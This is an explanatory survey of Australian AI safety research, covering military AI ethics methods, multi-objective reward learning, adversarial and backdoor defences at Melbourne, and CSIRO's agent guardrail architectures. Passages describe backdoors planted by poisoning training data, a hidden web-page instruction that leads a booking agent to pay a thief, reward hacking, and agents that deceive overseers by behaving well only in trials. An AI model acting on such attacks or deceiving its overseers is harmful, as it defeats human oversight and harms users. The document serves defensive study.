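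A weakness of the matrix is that teams enter the risk to the project's objectives, so they could fill in every column without saying who might get hurt. In the worked example, the issue is unjust bias in an algorithm, and the expected benefit is less risk to the project, for instance through more support from stakeholders.

### One operator and many vehicles

*Case Study* (Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan, 2022) was the first formal application of the Method. It examined an imagined command system based on a research prototype from Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States. The operator picks a "play", such as searching an area, and the software proposes a vehicle and a route. In a 2018 exercise, one person used the prototype to manage 17 uncrewed vehicles. Each would usually need about four people, so one operator could in principle replace 68. The imagined version also monitors the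 operator's voice and eyes, and takes over tasks when it detects strain.

Gaetjens and colleagues went through all 20 topics and wrote seven scenarios about the most serious risks. Several of them show what the facets mean in practice:

- **Responsibility.** A tired operator is busy with a complicated task, so the system starts assigning vehicles itself and shows less detail on the screen. Its choices get steadily worse and missions fail. The operator received a notice of each assignment but did not study them. It is unclear whether the operator should answer for the result.
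- **Governance.** A ground robot finds toys in a building, and the system classifies the people inside as probably children. Soldiers nearby suspect that they are fighters. The system gives no confidence rating, and the commander believes it and uses tear gas. The people inside are fighters, and they come out shooting.
- **Trust.** The voice monitor has learned mostly from white men who are native English speakers. It misjudges how other people cope with pressure, and Defence turns them down as operators.
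- **Traceability.** The software blocks a short cut through civilian airspace, although air traffic control has approved it. The operator cannot find out why, and the drone arrives too late.

The exercise raised more questions than it answered. Its main recommendations were that Defence write policies on accountability, training and data. It also exposed problems with the Method, which has many topics but no way of ranking them, and doesn't define several contested terms. The team suggested rating each topic from 1 to 3 for the system in question and concentrating on the 3s. One person worked on the study full-time for three months. Devitt helped write both the Method and this test of it.

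### Responsibility and the law of war

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Melbourne, had raised the problem of accountability in *Killer Robots* (2007). Suppose a weapon that learns from experience commits a war crime. Neither its programmers nor the commander who deployed it could have predicted the act, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Sparrow argued that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for each killing, so using such weapons would be wrong.

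Military doctrine gives a simpler answer by holding commanders accountable for what their forces do. Gaetjens and colleagues think this is fair only if commanders know enough about how a system reaches its recommendations. Otherwise an operator may become a "moral crumple zone", blamed for the actions of a machine they barely controlled. Gaetjens and colleagues in effect accept part of Sparrow's argument, but think training and better design can close the responsibility gap. This is plausible for a system that recommends routes, but less so for one that changes its own behaviour in the field.

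Rain Liivoja, a lawyer at the University of Queensland, led the centre's ethics and law programme with Galliott and worked on the legal side. Article 36 of a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. These reviews usually come late, when changes are expensive. Liivoja co-wrote a case study, also called *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022), which argues that legal review should begin during design.

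Their example is Athena AI, a program that looks for people and objects that soldiers may not attack, including the wounded, people who are surrendering and anything with a protected symbol. Athena resembles minimally-just AI, except that it alerts a human operator and does not control the weapon. A former military lawyer wrote scenarios involving hard decisions, and philosophers, lawyers and engineers turned the applicable rules into a 70-page framework, which the team reviews every six months.

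Roberson and colleagues describe this process in detail but do not report how often Athena misses a wounded soldier or mistakes a fighter for a civilian. Missing a wounded soldier could be especially dangerous, because an operator used to warnings may take the absence of one as permission to fire. Staff of both the centre and the company were among the authors, who left a thorough evaluation to later tests.

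### Whether operators trust the right advice

An operator should trust a machine only when it is likely to be right, which psychologists call calibrated trust. Devitt and colleagues report that some explanation of a system's actions seems to make operators more aware of the situation and reduce their workload, while too much explanation makes their performance worse.

In an experiment published in 2023, Shayne Loft of the University of Western Australia and colleagues from Defence tested whether seeing more of a program's reasoning helps people catch its mistakes. Participants chose the best uncrewed vehicle for each of a series of missions, with advice from a program that was sometimes wrong. One group saw more of the program's reasoning than the other, and everyone could check the advice with a calculator for a fee. When more money was at stake, participants checked more often and were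 better at rejecting bad advice. Seeing more of the reasoning saved time and led participants to check less, but it did not make their decisions more accurate. The participants risked small sums of money, so the result may not carry over to soldiers in combat.

### What the military work shares with alignment

Like alignment research, the Method addresses whether a machine will do what those in charge intend, and how they would know. Its topic on safety takes its list of problems from a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and others that helped to define the alignment field. The list includes reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward without doing what the reward was for, and scalable oversight, which means methods for people to reliably judge and guide systems that are better at the task than they are. The Method offers no solution to either. It suggests using simulations and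 trials to show that a system is safe, but warns that these guarantee little for a system that keeps learning.

The Method also assumes that bad motives come from people. Devitt and colleagues write that systems "do not have intrinsic integrity" and reflect the integrity of the people and organisations around them. But the ANU theorists had described agents that acquire a reason to deceive their operators even when everyone involved is honest. Such an agent might behave well in every trial but differently in the field.

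Alignment would not settle the argument over a ban, because a weapon that perfectly carries out a dictator's orders is aligned with its user, and such a weapon is what the 2015 signatories feared. Most of the centre's work is responsible AI engineering, while Walsh's campaign and Dubber and Lazar's later paper on military cyber agents are closer to catastrophic-risk research.

### After the centre

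Seven years of federal funding from mid-2018 would have ended in 2025. The Australian Department of Defence set up such centres for five to seven years, with one possible extension of up to three years. Six years after the centre began, its new chief executive, Glen Schafer, hoped in the Defence Connect article that it could "continue to play a role". The Queensland Government's *Trusted Autonomous Systems Limited (TAS)* lists the company under a name that no longer includes "Defence CRC", so the company seems to have continued after it stopped being a Defence centre.

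Australia did not adopt the ban that Walsh had sought. Its stated policy is to control weapons through nine stages, from the legal framework and design to evaluation after use. Meanwhile, it has been buying more autonomous systems. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Uncrewed/Autonomous Systems and their integration into the Joint Force*, the government expects these systems to play a key role in the armed forces. In April 2025 the Australian Department of Defence (2025) named trusted autonomy as a priority when it announced new university research grants. SafeGround's *Degrees of Defence* reports a growing debate over whether university work on autonomous weapons is compatible with academic openness and humanitarian values.

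Conroy, who had become the centre's chief scientist, took a similar approach into civilian government. She wrote rules for the Queensland government on assessing the risks of its own AI, and co-wrote a framework that became the national standard for governments in 2024. She also leads the air force's work on responsible AI as a reservist. In that role she helped to introduce an AI system, which she called "a helper, not a decider", on the P-8A Poseidon patrol aircraft.

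In May 2026, ABC News' *Kate Conroy appointed inaugural general manager of Australian AI Safety Institute* reported that Conroy had started work that month. The industry department confirmed her appointment but gave her title as general manager, AI governance, in charge of the team setting up the institute. ASPI's *Dr S. Kate Conroy* has since listed her as general manager of the institute itself. Daily Nous' *Philosopher to Head Australian Government’s AI Safety Institute* (2026) noted that she kept her air force role.

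## Safety research in computer science departments, 2018 to 2026

The ideal agent that Hutter's group studied at ANU tries to maximise one number, its reward. In 2018 Peter Vamplew and Cameron Foale of Federation University in Ballarat and Richard Dazeley of Deakin University argued that one number is a poor guide for a machine that serves people, because people want several things that conflict. With students and colleagues at their own universities and UNSW, they form the Australian Responsible Autonomous Agents Collective. Over the same years, computer scientists at the University of Melbourne worked on protecting AI systems from tampering with their inputs or training data.

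### Several rewards instead of one

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the agent receives a vector of rewards, with one entry for each thing its designers care about. Federation University's *Improving the safety of advanced AI systems* (2024) gives Vamplew's example of a self-driving car that should arrive quickly but also obey the road rules, keep its passengers comfortable and save fuel. If the car learns only to arrive quickly, it may speed down the wrong side of the road.

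The agent still has to choose between policies, or ways of behaving, that do well on different entries. The simplest method is linear weighting, which multiplies each entry by a fixed weight and adds the results. Suppose an agent has three policies:

| Policy | Task score | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless | 10 | 0 |
| Compromise | 4 | 4 |
| Idle | 0 | 10 |

If the task has weight $w$ and safety has weight $1-w$, the reckless policy scores $10w$, the compromise scores $4$ and the idle policy scores $10(1-w)$. The reckless policy scores at least 5 when $w$ is at least one half, and the idle policy scores more than 5 when $w$ is smaller. The compromise always scores 4, so no choice of weights selects it, even though neither of the other policies beats it on both task and safety. Vamplew, Dazeley and two co-authors wrote about this limitation in 2008, before they applied it to safety.

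A threshold solves the problem if the designer chooses it carefully. Under the rule "safety at least 3, then maximise the task", the reckless policy fails, and the compromise beats the idle policy 4 to 0 on the task. If the minimum is 5, only the idle policy passes, so the machine is safe but does nothing useful.

Researchers have proposed many ethical, legal and safety frameworks for constraining AI, all of which require a decision-maker to consider factors that may conflict. In *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem*, Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018) showed that utility functions can represent these frameworks, but argued that an agent maximising the expected value of a single utility handles the conflicts badly. They proposed that the agent keep the utilities separate and choose between actions with a non-linear rule, such as a threshold.

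Such rules are harder to apply when an agent can choose between policies at random. An agent that tosses a coin between the reckless and idle policies averages 5 on each objective, which looks better than the compromise, but half its runs score 0 on safety. If the agent were a robot working near people, the average would be little reassurance. The designer therefore has to decide whether the threshold applies to the average or to every run.

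### Agents that put things back

The group's main experiments concern side effects. A robot rewarded only for vacuuming might throw the furniture out of the window to reach the floor. Designers cannot list everything a robot should leave alone, so *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2021) gives the agent a second, general-purpose objective of leaving its surroundings as it found them.

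The second reward depends on a "potential", $\Phi(s)$, which falls as the state of the world $s$ moves away from the starting state. At each step the agent receives the change in potential. Over a whole task, the intermediate terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left[\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right]=\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The agent loses some reward when it moves a chair and regains the same amount when it puts the chair back. The total depends only on how the room looks at the end, so the agent may move the chair to clean under it. The designer does not have to tell the agent that chairs matter.

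The team tested the idea in small grid worlds, following a method that Jan Leike, Hutter's former student, had helped devise at DeepMind. The agent learns from a reward that omits something important, while the experimenters keep a hidden score that includes it. In a world called Doors, the agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 for each move. The hidden score also deducts 10 for leaving a door open.

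| Route | Moves | Task reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the doors, leaving them open | 6 | 44 | 34 or less |
| Through the doors, closing them behind it | 8 | 42 | 42 |
| Around by a corridor | 10 | 40 | 40 |

An agent rewarded only for its task leaves the doors open, while one that also tries to restore its surroundings closes them. In another world, the agent must push a box out of its way. It can either trap the box in a corner or take a longer route that lets it undo the move. In two more worlds, the agent carries bottles and may drop them if it carries two at once. It can pick up a dropped bottle in one of these worlds, but in the other the bottle breaks.

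The best agents put a threshold on impact and then maximised task performance. Once trained, they performed optimally in all four worlds, but they sometimes stalled during training. With breakable bottles, an agent that was still experimenting could reach a position where every useful move carried too much risk of breakage, so it stopped making progress. In some runs its task performance levelled off after about 2,000 attempts and recovered only at about 4,000.

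Other researchers replaced the threshold with a smooth curve on which losses count for more than gains. On one such curve, a gain of 2 counts as about 1.1 and a loss of 2 counts as about −6.4. Their agent learned faster in the breakable-bottles world because it never ignored the task entirely, but the threshold did better in the world with the box. Neither method was clearly better when the researchers multiplied the rewards by large or small factors, although they had expected the smooth curve to cope better.

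Vamplew, Foale and colleagues also found that noisy value estimates are a problem for multi-objective learning more generally. An agent estimates the value of each action from experience, and its estimates fluctuate. Under linear weighting, a small error changes an action's score only slightly, but with a threshold of 3, an estimate that drifts from 3.1 to 2.9 can rule out the best action. *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* examines this problem in environments where actions have random results. Several variants of the standard algorithm, as well as redesigned rewards, had limited success in finding the policy with the best average outcome, and noisy estimates were a critical reason.

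These experiments show that the method can work when a computer can measure how far a world has moved from its starting state, which in a grid world means counting open doors. In a hospital or an office, the agent would have to distinguish changes that matter from those that don't, including changes that people make. When a task requires large changes, the agent also should not put everything back.

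### The reply to "Reward is enough"

In 2021 David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, leading reinforcement learning researchers at DeepMind, published *Reward is enough*. They proposed that maximising reward in a sufficiently rich environment could produce every ability we associate with intelligence. For example, an agent rewarded for collecting round pebbles might have to learn to recognise pebbles, understand tides, use tools and persuade people to help. A single reward could also represent a weighted combination of goals or a dislike of risk. They regarded multi-objective methods as solutions to special cases, which a solution to the general problem would also cover.

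Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied in *Scalar reward is not enough*. The team of twelve included Foale, Dazeley and researchers from Europe and the Americas. They accept that a single reward may be enough for learning facts, imitation and simple forms of language. But they reverse the argument about generality, arguing that methods for vector rewards are more general than methods for single rewards. Because a single reward is a vector with one entry, vector methods can handle it too, whereas single-reward methods can't handle vectors with several entries.

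They also appeal to biology. Evolution selects for reproduction, but the animals it produces have many separate drives. Pain requires an immediate response, whereas hunger can wait for hours or days. Some brain regions seem to compare different goods on a common scale, but the relative values change with the animal's needs, so food is worth more when the animal is hungry. This evidence weakens Silver's side less than the team suggests. If evolution produced animals with many drives while selecting only for reproduction, a single reward might lead a machine to develop several goals of its own. The team concedes that this is possible but argues that designing the goals directly is more practical.

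The theoretical argument has a similar gap, because the three-policy example rules out linear weighting but not every way of combining the objectives into a single reward. A designer could total each objective's score at the end of a run, then give the agent its task score as a reward if safety reached 3, and 0 otherwise. The reckless and idle policies would then receive 0 and the compromise 4. A vector reward still has a practical advantage, because a single final reward does not show which objective the agent failed on. If the designers later raise the threshold, an agent trained on the single reward has to learn again, while one that has tracked the objectives separately can switch policies at once.

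Safety is the team's better reason for preferring vectors. They compare the pebble collector to the "paperclip maximiser", a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine consumes all available resources to make paperclips. They propose instead that the agent learn a range of policies, so that people can choose one, review the results, and switch to another if the results are bad. Because the objectives are separate, the agent can report what it traded away and what it would have done under different priorities.

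In one of the team's examples, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory. The control system recognises an animal but has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. The system should detect its own uncertainty and either request human input or shut down. If the parrot flies straight into the production line, the system has to act at once and submit its decision for review afterwards.

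The factory example works because someone included animal safety among the objectives. If every designer forgets an objective, the vector omits it just as a single reward would. The team also acknowledges that a superintelligent agent might deceive its overseers or reason in ways they cannot follow, and that separate objectives would not guarantee control. The team presented its argument to alignment researchers in a forum post, *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*.

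### Agents for people who disagree

In the 2021 experiments, the designers knew what they wanted. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) considered what to do when the people affected by a system disagree. They first distinguish between different values, such as honesty and harmlessness, and different people, who may rank those values differently. An agent could have one reward for each value or one for each person.

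With one reward per person, the agent needs a rule for combining their interests. One candidate sorts the results from worst-off to best-off and gives the worst-off more weight:

$$\mathrm{GGF}_w(v)=\sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i\,v_i^{\uparrow}$$

Here $d$ is the number of people, $v_i^{\uparrow}$ is the $i$-th lowest result and the weights $w_i$ get smaller as $i$ rises. Suppose one policy gives two people 9 and 1, and another gives them 4 each. The first has the higher average, but with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 it scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.6, and the second scores 4. The formula makes explicit how much priority the agent gives the worst-off, but people still have to agree on the weights and on whose results to include.

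An agent that has learned many policies can also adapt to the person it is interacting with. In a 2023 study, Hadassah Harland of Deakin worked with Dazeley, Vamplew, Francisco Cruz of UNSW and others to design an agent that watches a person's reaction after each of its actions. If the person seems displeased, it apologises, revises its estimate of what the person wants and changes policy.

Developers already train language models with several rewards, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Vamplew and colleagues describe one project that balances 19 rewards. Some of these projects combine the rewards linearly, a method the group had criticised. The group's preferred methods are hard to scale because most multi-objective algorithms work efficiently with only two to four objectives, while one standard psychological theory of human values has ten. There is also too little data on what different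 kinds of people want from AI. The group knew of no agent that handled both different values and different people.

### Funding and later work

The Collective has done this work on small grants. In February 2024 Founders Pledge, a British charitable initiative, gave Vamplew and Foale $127,000 (US$83,000) to employ a research assistant until mid-2025. The pluralism paper also acknowledges the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Future of Life Institute, two American organisations concerned with catastrophic risk. In 2022 Vamplew and Dazeley became the first Australians in the Future of Life Institute's community of AI safety researchers. Vamplew also co-wrote a 2024 paper on the need to ensure that advanced AI does not reduce human agency. A leading machine learning conference ranked it in the top 3.5 per cent of submissions.

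The group then sought money for another project, described in Manifund's *Mitigating Reward Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning Using Multiple Independent Reward Specifications*. Several people would each write a reward for the same task, and the agent would look for behaviour that scored well on all of them. One possible rule, maximin, picks the policy whose lowest score is highest. If one person's reward contains a loophole, a policy that exploits it should score badly on the other rewards.

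The idea comes from software engineering research at NASA in the 1980s, and it depends on different people making different mistakes. The applicants thought strongly correlated errors were very unlikely, but in 1986 the American computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 independently written versions of a program and found that they failed together much more often than expected by chance. People writing rewards might likewise all forget the same thing. The proposed study, with about 100 participants, would have tested this cheaply. The applicants also explained that safety work had gone slower than ideal "due to a lack of funding", since other projects paid for more of the researchers' time.

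The group's earlier theory is still in use. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) cites the 2008 paper on linear weighting and the reply to Silver. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a 2013 survey that Vamplew and Dazeley co-wrote, and examines the newer problem that agents can also exploit the way a system combines several rewards.

### Robustness and data protection at Melbourne

A system with a well-chosen goal can still fail if somebody tampers with its input. An adversarial example is an input, often an image, altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make an AI system misclassify it. James Bailey, Sarah Erfani and Benjamin Rubinstein at the University of Melbourne have worked with students and overseas colleagues on detecting adversarial examples and limiting their effects.

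An early method for detecting adversarial images used local dimension, a measure of how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from a data point. If the data lie on a flat sheet, doubling the distance takes in about four times as many neighbours; in a solid block, about eight times as many. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) found in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* that adversarial images tended to have a higher local dimension than normal ones inside a neural network, and built a detector on that difference.

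Within months, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, tested the Melbourne detector and other new defences against attackers who knew how each one worked. Accuracy with the detector fell to 5 per cent, while a network trained directly on adversarial images kept 47 per cent. A defence that catches existing attacks may give little protection against an attack designed to avoid it.

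Rubinstein and others have looked for guarantees that hold whatever method an attacker uses. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) describes a system for detecting malicious software. The system makes many copies of a file, deletes random parts of each, classifies the copies and takes a vote. A few edits to the original file affect only some of the votes, so the team can calculate how many edits it would take to change the result. For 91 per cent of test files, the system gave the right answer and no change of up to 128 bytes could alter it. This guarantee is mathematical, but it does not cover larger changes.

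The Melbourne group also tried to protect people's data from AI developers. In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) added faint patterns to photographs so that a network would learn the patterns instead of the real content. A network trained on the protected images classified ordinary ones with about 20 per cent accuracy, compared with about 95 per cent without protection. But the protection weakened quickly if some of the training images were unprotected. In *Image Shortcut Squeezing*, Zhuoran Liu, Zhengyu Zhao and Martha Larson (2023) found that simple image compression could undo most of the effect of this and similar methods. People could not then strengthen the protection on photographs they had already posted.

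More recent work deals with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants by altering training data. The system behaves normally until it meets a particular trigger. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) studied models that learn from images paired with captions, in which an attacker can plant a backdoor by altering only 0.01 per cent of the training data. The team found that the altered examples have unusually few close neighbours inside the model, so standard outlier detection methods can find them. The team could check millions of images in 15 minutes on four graphics processors. They also found an accidental backdoor in a widely used public dataset, and a popular model had already learned it.

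At Monash University, Anh Bui, Trung Le, Dinh Phung and others have studied how to remove harmful concepts from image generators. Erasing one concept tends to damage others, so in a 2024 paper they identified the concepts each erasure would affect most and trained the model to preserve them.

Nobody has solved the original problem of adversarial images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues report in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that by 2024 the best accuracy on altered images from the standard test of small images was about 74 per cent. Classifiers get almost all the unaltered images right. Most of the Melbourne work assumes a human attacker, so it belongs to AI safety but not to alignment. Research on backdoors is a partial exception, because a model that had learned to conceal a goal would be similarly hard to detect by testing. However,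 a detector that looks for altered training data would not find such a model if nobody had altered its data. Mathematicians at the same university have instead studied how training shapes what a network learns.

### The Responsible AI Research Centre in Adelaide

The South Australian government has put money into a larger organisation, the Responsible AI Research Centre, which is a partnership with CSIRO and Adelaide University. The university's Australian Institute for Machine Learning hosts the centre. The institute is the largest university group in Australia working on machine learning and computer vision. CSIRO contributes the software engineering expertise of Data61.

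Adelaide University's *Responsible AI Research Centre* sets out four themes. The first is misinformation, where researchers aim to trace the origin of AI-generated content and detect fakes. The second covers robots and other systems that must understand their physical surroundings to act safely. The third is causal AI, where the goal is to predict what an intervention will do, which correlations alone cannot show. The fourth, evaluation, is led by Dino Sejdinovic of Adelaide and Qinghua Lu of Data61 and is the closest to the Collective's concerns. Its researchers want AI systems to recognise when they don't know enough to answer safely and to ask for more data or human help.

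Most of this programme is responsible AI engineering, with some AI ethics. None of its themes is about systems that pursue the wrong goal or resist correction. Adelaide University says the state's funding contributed significantly to research breakthroughs, but does not identify them in its account of the centre.

The centre's leadership changed in its early years. Adelaide University's *AIML Director steps down, moves into new venture* (2026) announced that Simon Lucey, who had jointly led the misinformation theme, was stepping down as director of the host institute. He left the post in September to lead an AI venture. The university was also looking for a director for the centre, with applications closing on 9 November. Perrett Laver's *Director, Responsible AI Research Centre (RAIR)* calls for an international research record and experience of winning funding from several sources. The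 appointee will report to Lucey's successor as director of the institute.

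## CSIRO's Data61: from ethics principles to engineering safer AI agents, 2019 to 2025

In April 2019 Data61 published a discussion paper for the federal government that proposed eight ethics principles for AI. The government released a revised, voluntary set that November. It covers wellbeing, human-centred values, fairness, privacy and security, reliability and safety, transparency, accountability, and contestability, meaning people can challenge a decision that affects them. Over the next six years, software engineers at Data61 tried to work out what a company would have to build or do to follow the principles.

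### What the principles leave out

An engineer who has to make a system "accountable" could keep a log, name a responsible manager or add an off switch, but the principle does not specify which to do or how. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) complain in *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* that principles alone give practitioners "nothing much beyond truisms".

They also argue that researchers had focused on principles that are easy to express mathematically, such as fairness and privacy, and on algorithms rather than whole systems. A bank could test its lending model for bias, for example, and still give rejected applicants no way to appeal. The group wanted methods that covered the whole system, including the people who run it, from planning to daily operation.

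### The pattern catalogue

In software engineering, a pattern is a reusable solution to a recurring problem. The group was already collecting patterns for AI products when *Responsible-AI-by-Design* appeared in March 2022. For the full catalogue, Lu and colleagues searched for work published up to July that year and selected 205 academic papers and 69 items from companies, governments and other practitioners. They described each pattern in the same format, with its context, benefits, drawbacks and known uses. *Developing Responsible Chatbots for Financial Services* (2023), which applies the catalogue to banking, puts the total at 63 patterns: 24 for governance, 17 for the development process and 22 for the product itself.

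| Pattern | Type | What it does | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust mark | Governance | Gives consumers a simple seal of endorsement | Consumers may doubt that systems with the seal behave any better |
| Ethics committee | Governance | Reviews and monitors AI projects | Members may lack the expertise for a particular case |
| Phased deployment | Process | Releases a system to a small group of users first | Adds cost and complexity |
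| Bill of materials registry | Product | Records the version and supplier of every component | Needs frequent updates |

Some of the product patterns give people direct control. With a "mode switcher", an operator can turn off the AI component or approve each of its decisions before the system acts. An "ethical sandbox" runs an unproven component in an isolated environment, where its mistakes cannot affect the rest of the system.

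The evidence for a pattern is mainly that somebody already uses it. For example, Waymo's self-driving cars have redundant brakes and steering, and this is used to support a pattern in which identical components check one another. Known uses show that a pattern is practical, but they are weak evidence that it prevents harm. As an example of leadership commitment, the catalogue cites the independent AI ethics board at Axon, the American company that makes Tasers. Nine members of that board resigned in June 2022 after Axon announced plans for Taser-armed drones.

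### The question bank

The group also wrote questions to help organisations find risks in their own projects. For *QB4AIRA*, Lee, Perera and colleagues (2023) extracted 382 questions from five existing frameworks, those of the American standards agency NIST, the European Union, Canada, New South Wales and Microsoft. They merged the questions that overlapped, which left 293.

*Responsible AI Question Bank* (Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2024) presents a revised version with 245 questions in 26 categories. Ten of the questions come from the EU's AI Act and 22 from ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Accountability is covered by 57 questions and contestability by only four, as few of the source frameworks address contestability directly.

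The questions have three levels of detail. On transparency, an executive would ask whether all users can understand the system's output. A manager would ask whether the team designed the system to be interpretable from the start, and a developer would ask whether the team tried the simplest model that could do the job.

In 2023 the team tried the questions on eight projects in fields such as food, health and energy at a national research organisation. Assessors chose three to five questions for each principle and interviewed project leaders for an hour and a half. They returned a few months later with more detailed questions. The leader of a drug discovery project realised during an interview that nobody had considered who owned the chemical formulas held in university repositories. Accountability was the weakest area, mainly because projects had not recorded who was responsible for what.

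Participants complained that there were sometimes too many questions and that some did not suit a project's current stage. Lee and colleagues responded by assigning each question to a stage of development. They also warned that the results depend on whom the assessor interviews. The research leaders knew their whole projects, but an employee of a large company may know only one part.

The second trial ran from April 2023 to April 2024, involved 28 companies that develop or use AI, and produced a version for investors. Because yes-or-no questions can encourage what Lee and colleagues call a "checkbox mentality", this version pairs its 42 questions with measurements, such as the number of AI incidents a company has reported to outsiders. A high number could mean that the company is careless or that it is honest, so this measurement is hard to interpret.

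Both trials give some evidence that the questions are usable, and the first found risks that teams had missed. Neither compared the question bank with another method, so an experienced assessor without it might have found the same risks.

### A booking assistant inside the agent architecture

In late 2023 the group turned to AI agents. In *Towards Responsible Generative AI*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) proposed a reference architecture, a template for the parts of a system and how they fit together. They based it on 57 studies of agents and on their own projects.

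Suppose a traveller asks an assistant to book a flight to Perth and a hotel for a conference, for less than $1,500. The assistant first has to establish the goal. A "passive goal creator" does this from the typed request, while a "proactive" one might also read the calendar on the traveller's screen. Another component then turns the goal into a structured prompt that includes the budget.

The assistant keeps the details of the trip in short-term memory, which holds only as much text as the model can read at once. Older information, such as the traveller's dislike of night flights, stays in long-term memory until the assistant retrieves it.

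The assistant then plans the trip. A single-path planner produces one sequence of steps, such as finding a flight, finding a hotel and paying for both. A multi-path planner keeps several options at each step, which helps if the best flight sells out. The assistant can review its own plan, or ask another model or the traveller to check it for problems, such as a flight that lands after the conference opens.

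The execution engine then carries out the plan. It selects tools, such as an airline's booking service, and monitors each task. The architecture adds several safeguards around this process:

- An input guardrail removes the traveller's passport number before the request reaches another company's model.
- An execution guardrail checks each action against lists of what the assistant may and may not do. The assistant might search freely but need approval to pay.
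- A recorder stores what goes into and comes out of each component, so that an investigator can later find out where a wrong date came from.
- A registry of components lets the assistant refuse a hotel service of doubtful origin.
- An explainer gives reasons for the choice of flight, though Lu and colleagues warn that such explanations can be hard to verify.

They tested the template by matching its parts to those of two existing systems. In MetaGPT, several agents divide up the work of writing software. In HuggingGPT, a language model passes tasks to more specialised models. The comparison tested whether the template could describe real agents, but not whether an agent with these safeguards makes fewer harmful mistakes.

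*Agent Design Pattern Catalogue* (Liu, Lo and colleagues, 2024) expanded parts of the architecture into 18 patterns, using the same review and additional material from practitioners. It includes a decision chart to help engineers choose between the patterns. For example, the booking assistant could ask its model for the whole plan at once, or ask again at every step, which costs more but lets it use new information. If several agents work on the trip, they can vote on a decision, take different roles or debate until they agree.

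Data61 researchers used some of these patterns in their own software, including an assistant that reads a phone's screen and helps people use unfamiliar apps. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that most of the benefits and drawbacks in the catalogue still need to be measured properly.

The architecture may also become harder to apply as models improve. *A Reference Architecture for Designing Foundation Model based Systems* (2023), an earlier Data61 paper, predicted that foundation models could eventually absorb the other components of an AI system. If one model handled memory, planning and the choice of tools internally, engineers would have fewer places to add checks.

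### The arithmetic of layered guardrails

In *Swiss Cheese Model for AI Safety*, Shamsujjoha, Lu and colleagues (2024) reviewed 32 studies and found that existing guardrails mostly protected a single point, such as the user's prompt or the model's answer. If that guardrail failed, there might be nothing else to catch the error.

The team listed 14 desirable qualities, including accuracy, privacy and portability, and 13 actions that a guardrail can take. They then suggested which actions suit which parts of an agent. A guardrail could isolate a corrupted memory, for instance, or send a doubtful plan to a person.

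The paper's title refers to a model of accidents by the British psychologist James Reason. Each layer of protection resembles a slice of Swiss cheese, and an accident happens only when the holes in every slice line up. The benefit of extra layers therefore depends on whether they fail on the same cases. If $M_1$, $M_2$ and $M_3$ stand for a miss by each of three guardrails, the chance that all three miss a harmful action is

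$$P(M_1)\times P(M_2\mid M_1)\times P(M_3\mid M_1,M_2)$$

The second term is the chance that the second guardrail misses an action that the first has already missed. The third term is the chance that the last guardrail misses an action that got past both of the others. Suppose that each guardrail, tested alone, misses 10 per cent of harmful actions:

| Relationship between failures | Calculation | Harmful actions that get through |
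|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.1 per cent |
| Partly shared | 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 | 4 per cent |
| Identical | 0.1 × 1 × 1 | 10 per cent |

Three guardrails can therefore be anywhere from no better than one to a hundred times better, depending on how often they fail together. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give a more extreme example with ten safety techniques that each fail 10 per cent of the time. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, and one in ten if they always coincide. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often favour a technique that fails in different circumstances from the rest over a more reliable one that fails in the same circumstances.

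The booking assistant's guardrails could easily fail together. A hotel's web page might contain a hidden instruction to send the payment to a thief. If the same language model writes the plan, reviews it and approves the payment, that instruction could get past all three steps. A fixed rule that allows payments only to approved companies would not have this weakness. Shamsujjoha and colleagues cover both fixed rules and guardrails based on AI models, but they assume that different layers have different weaknesses. They treat testing the architecture in operation as outside the paper's scope.

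According to *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026), layered guardrails are now standard industry practice but rarely guarantee safety. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) adds that filters usually cannot make an agent safe if it has broader access to tools than it needs. For example, a booking assistant with a card limited to $1,500 can do less damage than one with access to the traveller's bank account, even if both have the same guardrails.

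### Evaluating whole systems

Developers often test the model at the centre of a system more thoroughly than the system itself. Xia and Zhu (2024), in *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety*, give the example of a self-driving car, which must steer around objects as well as recognise them accurately to be safe. Similarly, testing only a booking assistant's language model would not reveal that the assistant might try again and buy a second ticket if the airline's website is slow to confirm a payment.

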